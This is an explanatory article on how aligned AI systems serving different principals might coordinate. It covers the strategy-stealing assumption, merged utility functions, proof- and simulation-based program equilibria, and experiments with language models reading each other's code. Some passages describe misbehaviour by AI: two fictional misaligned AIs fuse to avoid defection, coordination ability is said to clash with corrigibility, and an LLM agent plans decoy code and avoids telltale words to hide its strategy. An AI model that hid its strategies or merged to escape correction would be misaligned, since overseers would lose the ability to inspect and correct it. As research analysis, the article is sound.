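# How aligned AI systems serving different people could coordinate: commitment, verification and AI-mediated bargaining

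## Why several aligned AI systems may be outmatched by one unified rival

An AI system is aligned when it tries to do what the person or group it serves wants. That person or group is the system's *principal*, the economists' term for a party on whose behalf someone else acts. A system aligned with one principal need not do what any other principal wants, so even if alignment succeeded, the world could contain many capable systems pursuing different goals. One might work for a shipping firm, another for its competitor, and others for governments, charities and private citizens. These systems would often gain by working together, but they would also often have reason not to trust one another.

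Research on how aligned AI systems could coordinate draws on game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide), computer security, the economics of contracts and auctions, and, more recently, experiments with language models. Part of the motive is that failed deals waste resources. A more specific worry is a *unified rival*, meaning one AI system, or many copies of it, pursuing a single goal. Copies with one goal have no conflict of interest to settle before they act. If that makes them more efficient, they could gain ground on a collection of aligned systems that started out far larger, even if each of those systems served its own principal perfectly.

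### The argument from 99 groups

The case for not worrying about a unified rival rests on symmetry. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AI systems control the other 99%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with 1%, like the rival. If every group gains influence as effectively as the rival does, all 100 parties should end up with equal shares, so the humans would together keep 99%.

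Jessica Taylor proved a precise version of this claim in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a *unit-sum* game, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a total of 1 among the players, with no negative shares. The division may also depend on a fact about the environment that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if swapping players along with their actions only swaps their shares, so that no position is better than another. Taylor's theorem applies to a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players in a symmetric game, where k is a whole number above 1. Given the policies of everyone outside it, the coalition has a policy that secures an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact is. The example of the 99 groups is the case where k is 100.

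The proof treats everyone outside the majority as one opposing coalition. The majority divides itself into k − 1 groups of the opponents' size, and any players left over can act as they like. Each group independently draws its members' actions from the same probability distribution that the opponents use. By symmetry, all k groups, including the opponents, have the same expected share. Since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, the opponents' expected share is at most 1/k.

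Taylor points out that the 99 groups do not have to coordinate with each other for this to work. But the members of each group must coordinate to carry out a joint plan, just as the opponents do. This takes little effort for a rival made of copies. A group of people and firms holding 1% of the world's resources has internal disagreements, yet the theorem assumes it can act as one.

Another of Taylor's results shows how much a majority can gain by acting as one. In one game, everyone picks one of 1,000 options, and those who pick the most popular option share the total payoff. A majority that secretly agrees on a random option always wins, while the outsiders can only guess and together expect at most a thousandth of the total. A majority whose members cannot agree on an option does not get this advantage.

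Copying is also harder in practice than in the mathematics. The best way to gain resources depends on an agent's position and what it already has, so a coalition would have to copy another's method of turning circumstances into a plan. Taylor left open how it could infer that method from the other coalition's behavior.

### The strategy-stealing assumption and its ninth failure

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) named the premise needed to apply this argument to the real world. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size could do something comparable and gain about as much *flexible influence*, meaning power and resources whose use people can decide later. The assumption specifies flexible influence because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas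 an unaligned AI may know exactly what it wants.

"Stealing" is a term from game theory. In the discussion under the post, Christiano explained that an aligned system would find its strategy by using whatever procedure the rival had used, rather than by watching the rival and imitating it. This looks feasible for much of what a rival might do. If an unaligned AI can make money by some plan, an aligned AI can follow the same plan and send the money to a different account.

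Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default, without proving it, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the failure to align AI systems at all the most important. The ninth, "Short-term unity and coordination", which he credits to Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, would remain a problem even if alignment were solved. Some agents have values that are easy to state, represent formally and reason about, and AI systems may be especially likely to have such values. Two such agents can write down an explicit compromise between their goals and pursue it together. Two groups of humans who want flexible influence can't do this because their goals aren't settled. They can pool their resources, but they then need a way to govern what the pool produces, over years in which each group may change its mind about how to use it. So the unaligned systems could form one very efficient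 coalition while the humans fail to form 99 others to match it.

Some invented figures show how a difference in growth rates could matter. Let the rival start with 1% of all resources and grow by 10% a year. If human holdings also grow by 10%, the rival stays at 1%. If friction among the humans holds their growth to 8%, the rival has about 6% after a century and catches up after about 250 years, when (1.10/1.08) raised to the number of years reaches 99. If friction holds human growth to 5%, the rival catches up in about 99 years. A one-time advantage would matter much less: a rival that gained 20% from its unity once, then grew at the same rate as everyone else, would go from 1% to about 1.2% and stay there. The rival's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether the losses from disunity compound, and Christiano does not say whether he expects them to.

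Christiano gives reasons to think the problem is bounded. The damage cannot exceed what a large coalition gains in efficiency, and it shrinks as people find better ways to govern shared resources. He is fairly optimistic about finding them, since people could use lotteries or votes, or divide a joint venture's proceeds fairly and negotiate afterward about their use. He adds that many of these procedures work much better among people who expect to have similar preferences, or who trust each other not to demand concessions under threat. The principals of the world's AI systems may not meet that condition. Christiano also notes that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying it. But stopping a rival is itself a joint project, which each member of the majority would rather leave to the rest.

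He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to act on, as long as one then studies how it fails.

### Doubts about the assumption

Many of his readers drew a less hopeful conclusion from the same list. A poll under the post asked for the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Of the 23 readers who answered, 18 put it below 50%, and the median answer was 28%. The group is small and self-selected, but its doubts are a reason not to cite the assumption as if it were established. Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for a newsletter on alignment research, thought humans with 99% of resources would probably keep at least 99%, provided they had solved alignment and were not fighting among themselves (the ninth failure on the list).

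In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected to an early step in Christiano's argument. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, because otherwise there would be changes they would all prefer. Wei Dai thought this amounted to saying that coordination is easy in the long run, when it might well be hard.

Wei Dai (2026), in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, describes a game that at most one of two players can win. Both players value their own victory at 3. Player A values B's victory at 2 and a loss for both at 0, while player B values anything other than its own victory at 0. A moves first and can pass, surrender and let B win, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choices, and B's button gives B the 60% chance. If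 both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

We can solve the game by working backward. B would press the button, since pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A loses outright, despite having every move that B has and going first, because A has more to lose from ruin. Taylor's theorem does not apply here, since ruin destroys value and the payoffs no longer add up to a fixed total. For the same reason that A loses, a reckless minority can profit from threats that a cautious majority cannot copy.

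Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that once people have almost completely solved alignment, the contest is mostly unit-sum, at least for those who care chiefly about long-run resources, because there is a roughly fixed amount of universe to divide. Wei Dai answered with a second model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another by burning part of what they own. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with (0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*). In equilibrium, each burns 0.25, half of its holdings, and they split the contested galaxy evenly, finishing with 0.75 each. If both had burned almost nothing, each would have finished with nearly 1. Greenblatt doubted that a real race would consume nearly as much, because fast probes may use only a tiny fraction of available resources, but he also said he had not looked into this seriously.

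Whether or not its physics is realistic, the model gives a clear way to measure the loss from disunity. The two galaxies are worth 2 together, but the players end up with 1.5 because they race. A single owner of both halves would have had no reason to race. The full value of 2 is the *joint optimum*, the most the parties could gain in total if they acted as one agent. The gap between the joint optimum and what a coalition of separate agents gets measures the coalition's remaining disadvantage against a unified rival.

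### Merging values

Perhaps the most direct way for several AI systems to act as one agent is to merge. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggests that AI systems may be able to coordinate far more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for instance by merging. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it. To merge, two agents replace their separate utility functions with a single compromise function, or build a successor that has the compromise function and hand their resources over to it. The simplest compromise is a weighted sum, w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂, in which the weight w determines how much the merged agent cares about each party's goal. After the merger, neither party can cheat the other because they are no longer separate agents. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman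 AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, two misaligned systems, one American and one Chinese, do something similar by setting up a joint entity of hundreds of thousands of instances of both, so that neither will defect.

Wei Dai argues that agents that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have little reason to maintain any. This is a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that humans could live safely among far more capable machines so long as the machines kept the peace among themselves by the same laws that protected human property. Dai also argues that anyone who wants aligned systems to stay competitive has to preserve their ability to coordinate, and that this ability may clash with corrigibility, the property of letting a principal correct an AI system or shut it down.

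Real systems may not be able to merge like this. Some readers of Wei Dai's post objected that advanced AI systems may have no explicit utility function, only goals that are spread through a neural network and that nobody can separate out. One of them added that coordination might even be harder for AI systems than for people, because a person has one body and can't easily hide from the police, while it may be easy for a program that can copy itself anywhere to break a promise. Wei Dai's more general answer was that designers can explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution did, and will favor those that coordinate well because coordination is useful. That is reasonable to expect in the long run, but it does not establish that any particular method works.

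Even if merging were easy, principals might not want it. They would have to settle now what the joint agent will pursue and how much weight each party's values get, and people who want flexible influence are not ready to do that. If an AI system has misunderstood its principal, the misunderstanding becomes part of the merged agent, and the principal can no longer correct it alone. A person who has handed everything over to a joint successor also has no separate resources to fall back on if the compromise turns out badly. Principals would mostly like to have the merged agent's efficiency while keeping their own values and AI systems.

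### Enforcement or bargaining

A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested that a big obstacle to human cooperation is bargaining over how to split the benefit. Smarter agents would still have to split it, so the commenter saw no clear reason why AI systems would find this easier.

Wei Dai thought that enforcing deals was usually the bigger difficulty. Large companies lose a lot to shirking, monitoring, infighting and red tape. Everyone might gladly agree to stop all this, but no one can enforce the agreement. Similarly, academia rewards researchers for publishing papers because that deal is easy to enforce, while a deal to reward work on the most important problems would be much harder to enforce.

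The commenter gave children fighting over a toy, couples arguing about the dishes, and war as examples, then partly withdrew the point about war. If both sides knew who would win, and each knew that the other knew, they could agree on the result without fighting. On this view, war comes from missing information, which AI systems might be better at supplying.

Wei Dai replied that information is not enough either. Suppose both countries know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops A from attacking anyway. The chance that A ends up ruling B then rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B has good reason to refuse the die. Paying B to submit peacefully also fails, since A could take the payment back after the takeover. Another participant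 pointed out that the two sides also need to know what the war would cost, and that as agents get smarter, their ability to deceive may improve as fast as their ability to detect deception.

Wei Dai has the stronger argument about war, but that doesn't show that enforcement is the main obstacle everywhere. For example, a couple who could bind themselves to any dishwashing schedule would still have to agree on one.

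### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest form of the enforcement problem. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Both players would prefer the top left cell, where both cooperate and get 2 each. Moving there from mutual defection would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party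 better off and none worse off. It would raise the total from 2 to 4, the joint optimum, which a single agent playing both sides would choose. Better alignment does not help, because an AI system that serves A faithfully will do what is better for A, which is to defect.

Talking beforehand does not help much either, since a player who means to defect can promise to cooperate. The players need a *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe the maker will carry out. But if A binds itself to cooperate no matter what, B defects and gets 3. A is safe only with a conditional commitment to cooperate if B has bound itself too, and to act on that condition, A must find out whether B has.

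Suppose they manage it and can also pay each other. Cooperation then produces 4 to divide, while each player's *disagreement point*, what it gets if there is no deal, is 1. Any split between A and B from 3–1 to 1–3 leaves neither worse off than mutual defection. Equal shares look natural here because the game is symmetric. When principals differ in wealth, in what they contribute and in how badly they need a deal, no split is as obvious, and each can hold out for the one that suits it.

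A coalition of aligned systems therefore needs binding promises, information its members can trust, and an agreement on how to divide the gains. Having some of these does not guarantee the others. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that nobody has private information, yet its agents still face a bargaining problem. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that successful alignment would not by itself remove the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems. He also argues that people cannot safely leave the problem for those systems to solve, because the developers who build them are better placed to coordinate than their more far-sighted successors will be.

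## Agents that read each other's decision procedures before acting

A conditional commitment to cooperate works only if each player can check what the other has committed to. People can seldom do this because they can't inspect each other's intentions. It is easier with software, because a program's text determines what the program does and other programs can read that text. Suppose A and B each write a program that takes the text of the other's program as input and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect, with the payoffs in the table above.

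A and B now choose programs instead of moves. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, each able to read the others, in which no party gains by changing only its own program. The moves these programs produce need not be an equilibrium of the original game, so mutual cooperation becomes possible even though the players meet only once. This assumes that each party runs the program it shows, and ensuring that is a separate problem.

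### Cooperating with an identical text

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz describes the simplest program that works. It cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own, and otherwise defects. When both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to change. The same is true for A. The program also never leaves its owner with 0, since it cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate back. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described the same idea in the 1980s.

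The rule avoids circular reasoning because it only compares the text of two files, character by character, and does not predict anything. This also makes it easy to break. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the two programs defect on each other if one player adds a comment to the code, even though the comment does not affect how the program runs. They also defect if one player writes the rule in Python and the other in C++. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but people would then have to work out in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and redo the work after every update. This makes the approach close to useless for a coalition of firms and governments that each maintain their own software.

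### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program would base its choice on what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms behind the proofs are sound, FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, so none can exploit it.

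When FairBot meets another FairBot, the two cooperate. This result is much less obvious, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will. It looks as if neither can go first, so both searches should end without a proof. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also strong enough to express statements about programs and proofs. Write ⊢ P when these axioms prove P, and write □P for the statement, itself expressible in arithmetic, that a proof of P exists. Löb's theorem is:

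If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when they also prove P. This is odd, because we would like to assume that every statement with a proof is true.

Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". It follows from FairBot's code that if P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. So □P → P has a proof, and by Löb's theorem P has one too. FairBot's search finds that proof, and both copies cooperate.

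This may look like sleight of hand, so it helps to see where the regress goes. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give the argument in words, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Logic allows a sentence to refer to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then there is a proof of what S asserts, and checking the proof of S shows that S has one. Putting these together gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
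3. A proof that both cooperate causes both to cooperate. So if S has a proof, both cooperate. But that is exactly what S asserts, so steps 2 and 3 have just proved S.
4. Since S now has a proof, both programs cooperate.

A single sentence that refers to itself replaces the endless regress of "A expects that B expects that A expects...", so no agent has to work through it.

The argument works even if the two programs are not copies of each other. Let A stand for "the first program cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first". Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would also prove each separately, so both would be true. Löb's theorem then implies "A and B". The programs can be written in different languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can search for proofs from different axioms, provided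 the two sets of axioms have enough in common.

Real computers cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A program that checks every proof of up to k characters still cooperates with its copy if k is large enough for the required proof to fit, and defects otherwise. The result covers any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will.

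FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Whether this is a fault depends on what the other "player" is. Barasz and colleagues describe a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus has "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, but that gives the person no reason to cooperate in return. Their alternative, PrudentBot, adds a second test to FairBot's. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this test but an unconditional cooperator fails, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. The second test requires slightly stronger axioms, which include the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption,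 PrudentBot could not rule out FairBot finding a "proof" of something false.

No program, including PrudentBot, is best against every possible opponent. For any two programs of this proof-based kind that ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with the first and defects against the second. An opponent could therefore defect against PrudentBot because it is prudent, while cooperating with a less prudent program.

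### When leniency leads to defection

Critch and colleagues compare two rules. The strict rule, which is FairBot with a limit on proof length, defects unless it finds a proof that the other agent will cooperate. The lenient rule cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other agent will defect. Because the lenient rule cooperates by default, one would expect it to do better against its own copy than the strict rule does.

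The lenient program does worse than the strict one, because for large limits on proof length, two strict programs cooperate and two lenient programs defect. The reasoning is the same as before with the moves swapped. If there is a proof that the lenient program defects against its copy, the program finds it and defects, so a proof of the claim would make it true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty asked about the strict case, around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

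The length limit can also change the result. A lenient program that checks proofs of at most 10 characters cooperates with an opponent that always defects, because proving that the opponent defects takes more than 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it defects. Critch and colleagues could only conjecture that a strict program exploits a lenient one when both have large limits, even though each program is a few lines long and fully visible.

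The cooperative result extends to programs that randomize their choices. Suppose each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. Then the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

The researchers suggest that something similar may hold for organizations. Two institutions that get along mainly because neither understands the other well might come into conflict once they become transparent, if each would defect as soon as it could confidently predict the other's defection. They advise an institution that expects to become transparent to adopt the strict policy beforehand. The theorem covers only programs, and applying it to institutions is an analogy. The proof relies on constructing a self-referring sentence and deriving its consequences, and it is hard to say what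 in a company's bylaws would correspond to that.

### Cooperating on the result of a simulation

Searching for a proof by trying every possible string in order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems don't depend on the search order, so programs could try the most likely proofs first, and two programs that began with the right one would finish in a fraction of a second. That helps when both programs are easy to reason about. But Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave. It may also be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes an open tournament from 2013 in which programs received each other's source code.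 Attempts to analyze the code went so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

Running a program is much easier than proving things about it. A program can simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but if both players use this rule, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would act against this same program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright. Each simulation above it then copies that result, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

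The standard payoffs show why cooperation is the best reply. Let the opponent cooperate with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In this game, a player starts from 1, gains 2 if the other side cooperates, and gives up 1 by cooperating itself. So the opponent expects

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This payoff rises with p whenever ε is below 1/2, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. If ε is 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets 1.1 and one that always cooperates gets 2. If ε were 0.6, the program would give defectors too much, because an opponent would get 2.2 by always defecting and still only 2 by always cooperating.

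A smaller ε leaves less for a defector to exploit but takes longer to run. The chain of simulations stops at each step with probability ε, so its average length is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 simulations when ε is 0.05 and 99 when it is 0.01. Running that many simulations takes almost no time if the agent is a few lines of code, but could be impractical if it is an AI system that deliberates for hours before making a decision.

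The simulated program must also be unable to detect that it is in a simulation. An opponent that could detect this would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game, and collect 3. Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally. Oesterheld returned to this problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

Members of a coalition might choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) addresses whether those methods work together. Löb's theorem suggests that FairBot and the simulating program would cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the simulating program always cooperates with FairBot, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The simulation of FairBot then returns cooperation, so the simulating program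 cooperates whether or not it runs the simulation. The claim is therefore true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem again implies that a proof exists. This cooperation is much more robust than cooperation based on matching texts, which a stray comment could end.

In the cases so far, both agents could read each other's decision procedures. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions work by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer on games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some of its payoff to do so. Two small games show how one-sided simulation can help or harm.

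The first is a game of trust. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles the money to $6, and player 2 then either keeps everything or returns $4. Without simulation, player 2 would keep everything, so player 1 sends nothing and they end up with $3 and $0. Now suppose player 1 can pay 30 cents to learn in advance what player 2's program will do. If player 1 always paid, player 2 would always return the $4, but then there would be no point in paying. In equilibrium, both players therefore randomize. Player 1 pays two-thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money without checking, while player 2's program returns the $4 nine times out of ten. On average player 1 ends up with $3.60 and player 2 with $2, so both gain, and their combined total is 40 cents short of the $6 maximum.

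In the second game each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the sides match and loses a dollar if they don't. Without simulation each expects to break even. If player 1 can pay 30 cents to see player 2's choice first, player 1 wins every time and gains 70 cents while player 2 loses a dollar. Simulation here only transfers money from one player to the other, at a cost of 30 cents. Being readable is useful when the parties could gain by trusting each other, but in a pure contest it only exposes whoever is easier to read.

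### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Programs are only one way to make one commitment depend on another. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, offers a general theory that also covers contracts, agents and newspaper advertisements. The paper warns that such commitments can be circular. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on its final move. In one example, a divorcing couple is in a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with flexible lawyers and fight everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse would gain by switching.

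Their main result is a *folk theorem*, a theorem showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. A player's *minimax* payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can; in the standard prisoner's dilemma this is 1. For any two-player game with finitely many moves, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of commitments that makes every outcome giving both players at least their minimax payoff an equilibrium. The commitments are voluntary, so each player can still decline to commit and play the original game. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs and any number of players, but only for outcomes that players can reach by randomizing independently.

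Agents can do much better by randomizing together than by randomizing separately. Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to enter a market. If both enter they get 1 each, if only one enters it gets 10 and the other 0, and if neither enters they get nothing. If they randomize separately and with the same probability, they can get at most about 2.8 each on average. If they toss a fair coin to decide which one enters, they average 5 each. To do this without trusting each other with the coin, each firm can submit a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum serves as the coin toss. As long as one firm picks its number uniformly at random, the other cannot influence the result.

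The theorem allows far too many equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. So is an arrangement in which B always cooperates, A cooperates only 51% of the time, and any change to B's program makes A's defect for certain. A gets 2.49 and B gets 1.02, but B would get at most 1 by changing its program. The theory doesn't single out the equal split, or even the joint optimum, from the other equilibria.

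If the parties expect different equilibria, they may not reach any. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants that have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing. One possible program insists on its principal's favorite slot but yields to an opponent that never will. If each principal thinks the other has probably submitted this program, each does best to submit one that never yields. The two programs then fail to agree, even though each can read the other's code, because the principals chose them by guessing what the other would submit. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate such failures, which makes this a question of bargaining.

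### More than two parties

Tennenholtz's program for larger groups contains a table listing each player's part in the agreed plan and, for every player who might deviate, what the others must do to hold that player to its minimax payoff. Everyone submits the same text. If one player's text differs, the others look up the punishment for that player and carry it out. This works against any single deviator, but if two players have changed their programs, the rest punish only the one listed first. The scheme also becomes more fragile as the group grows, because a harmless edit by any member makes all the others punish that member.

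Proof-based cooperation extends more easily to groups, at least in theory. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that all the others will. A proof that everyone cooperates would then cause everyone to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. However, if the others cannot prove that a particular member will cooperate, they all defect. A less strict rule would have to specify who can be left out and what happens to their share, and the logic gives little guidance on either. Barasz and colleagues list as an open problem how three agents that can read each other's code would divide a prize they lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

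Simulation may never stop once there are three programs. If each one simulates the other two, every simulation can start two more, and they multiply faster than they finish. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability that the simulations ever stop is at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05, this bound is about 5%.

In some games, a program only needs to simulate one other player, chosen at random. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where a defection by anyone leads everyone to defect, because no program needs to know who defected first. It fails when the punishment has to target the player who cheated, because a program that sees player 2 defect in a simulation can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or punishing player 3.

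Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program reads down the list until it finds a number below ε, then imagines as many earlier rounds as there were numbers before that one. If there were none, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every program in each earlier round, giving them the list with some of the first entries removed. The process must end because every simulated program finds a smaller count than the program that started it. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so the programs also need to store and reuse results; otherwise the average running time is infinite for small ε. With the shared list, programs of this kind can sustain every outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, including outcomes that need joint randomization.

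Some of these outcomes cannot be reached without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who alone tries to run off with the treasure gets 14, and the others get nothing. The pirates can also hire lawyers, and if at least two do so, everyone gets 9. To punish a runaway, both of the others must therefore hire lawyers on the same occasion. With separate random numbers, one pirate's simulations may reveal the cheating while the other's do not, and a single lawyer has no effect. A pirate who cheats three-quarters of the time gets more than 10 pieces on average, whatever the other two do. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program relying on simulation alone can secure full cooperation in this game without shared randomness.

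The obstacle disappears in games where each player's move changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, regardless of what the others do. In those games the punishments add up even when the punishers act at different times, and each player can use its own random numbers.

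## What language models do when they can read each other's strategies

In 2013, members of the web forum LessWrong held a tournament in which each of 21 programs played one round of the prisoner's dilemma against every other. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. According to the forum post *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the winner defected about 80% of the time and scored 39 points.

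Much of that ranking was luck. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the results, the winner dropped to third and the other two random programs to sixth and seventh. The new leader cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated and defected against everyone else. The runner-up had defected in every match of the original tournament. So a program could do better than chance by using its opponents' code, but the top two rarely cooperated.

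The entrants gave several reasons why reading their opponents' code helped so little. Few of them knew Scheme, the required programming language, and most wrote something simple. The few who wrote elaborate programs had prepared for similarly elaborate opponents. A program that simulated a random player might see it cooperate, cooperate in return, and then lose when the random player defected in the actual match. Another program searched for suspicious words such as "eval" and "thread", so it would have cooperated with a plain defector whose code contained none of them.

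### Reading and rewriting code

Language models are much better at following what a program does. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces SPARC, a benchmark built from 239 programs people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model reads a program and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to get the right answer. They also tested the models on a version with comments removed and strategy names masked, and on another in which random characters replaced nearly every name in the code.

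The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted programs correctly 88% of the time with names masked and 84.2% with the code obfuscated, so it was mostly relying on the programs' logic rather than their labels. Some weaker models did well only when they reasoned step by step, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that randomize were harder to predict.

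A 12% error rate matters more in a coalition than in a single encounter. If ten agents each read the other nine, they make 90 readings, and at that rate about 11 would be wrong. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but nobody wrote the SPARC programs to fool a reader. A reader that knows how a program treats an opponent that always cooperates may still not know how it treats one that would retaliate.

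Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. Every agent used the model Kimi K2, and each pairing lasted ten stages. At each stage after the first, an agent read its opponent's last program, described a new strategy in words and turned it into code. The two programs then played a game, during which each could read the other's current code. The games were a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points.

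The researchers gave the agents one of three goals. Payoff-seeking agents only had to maximize their score. Cooperative agents had to do so as cooperatively as they could, defending themselves if necessary. Deceptive agents could mislead their opponents through the logic or appearance of their code.

The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents in either game. Agents of every type generally did best against cooperative agents, but the deceptive and payoff-seeking agents exploited cooperative agents only moderately.

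One of them did show what hiding a strategy in code might look like. Its program for the Coin Game predicted the opponent's next move and chose the best reply. The written plan called for a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, and for code that never mentioned "simulation" or "look-ahead". The finished program had bland names but no decoy, so a careful reader could still have worked out what it did.

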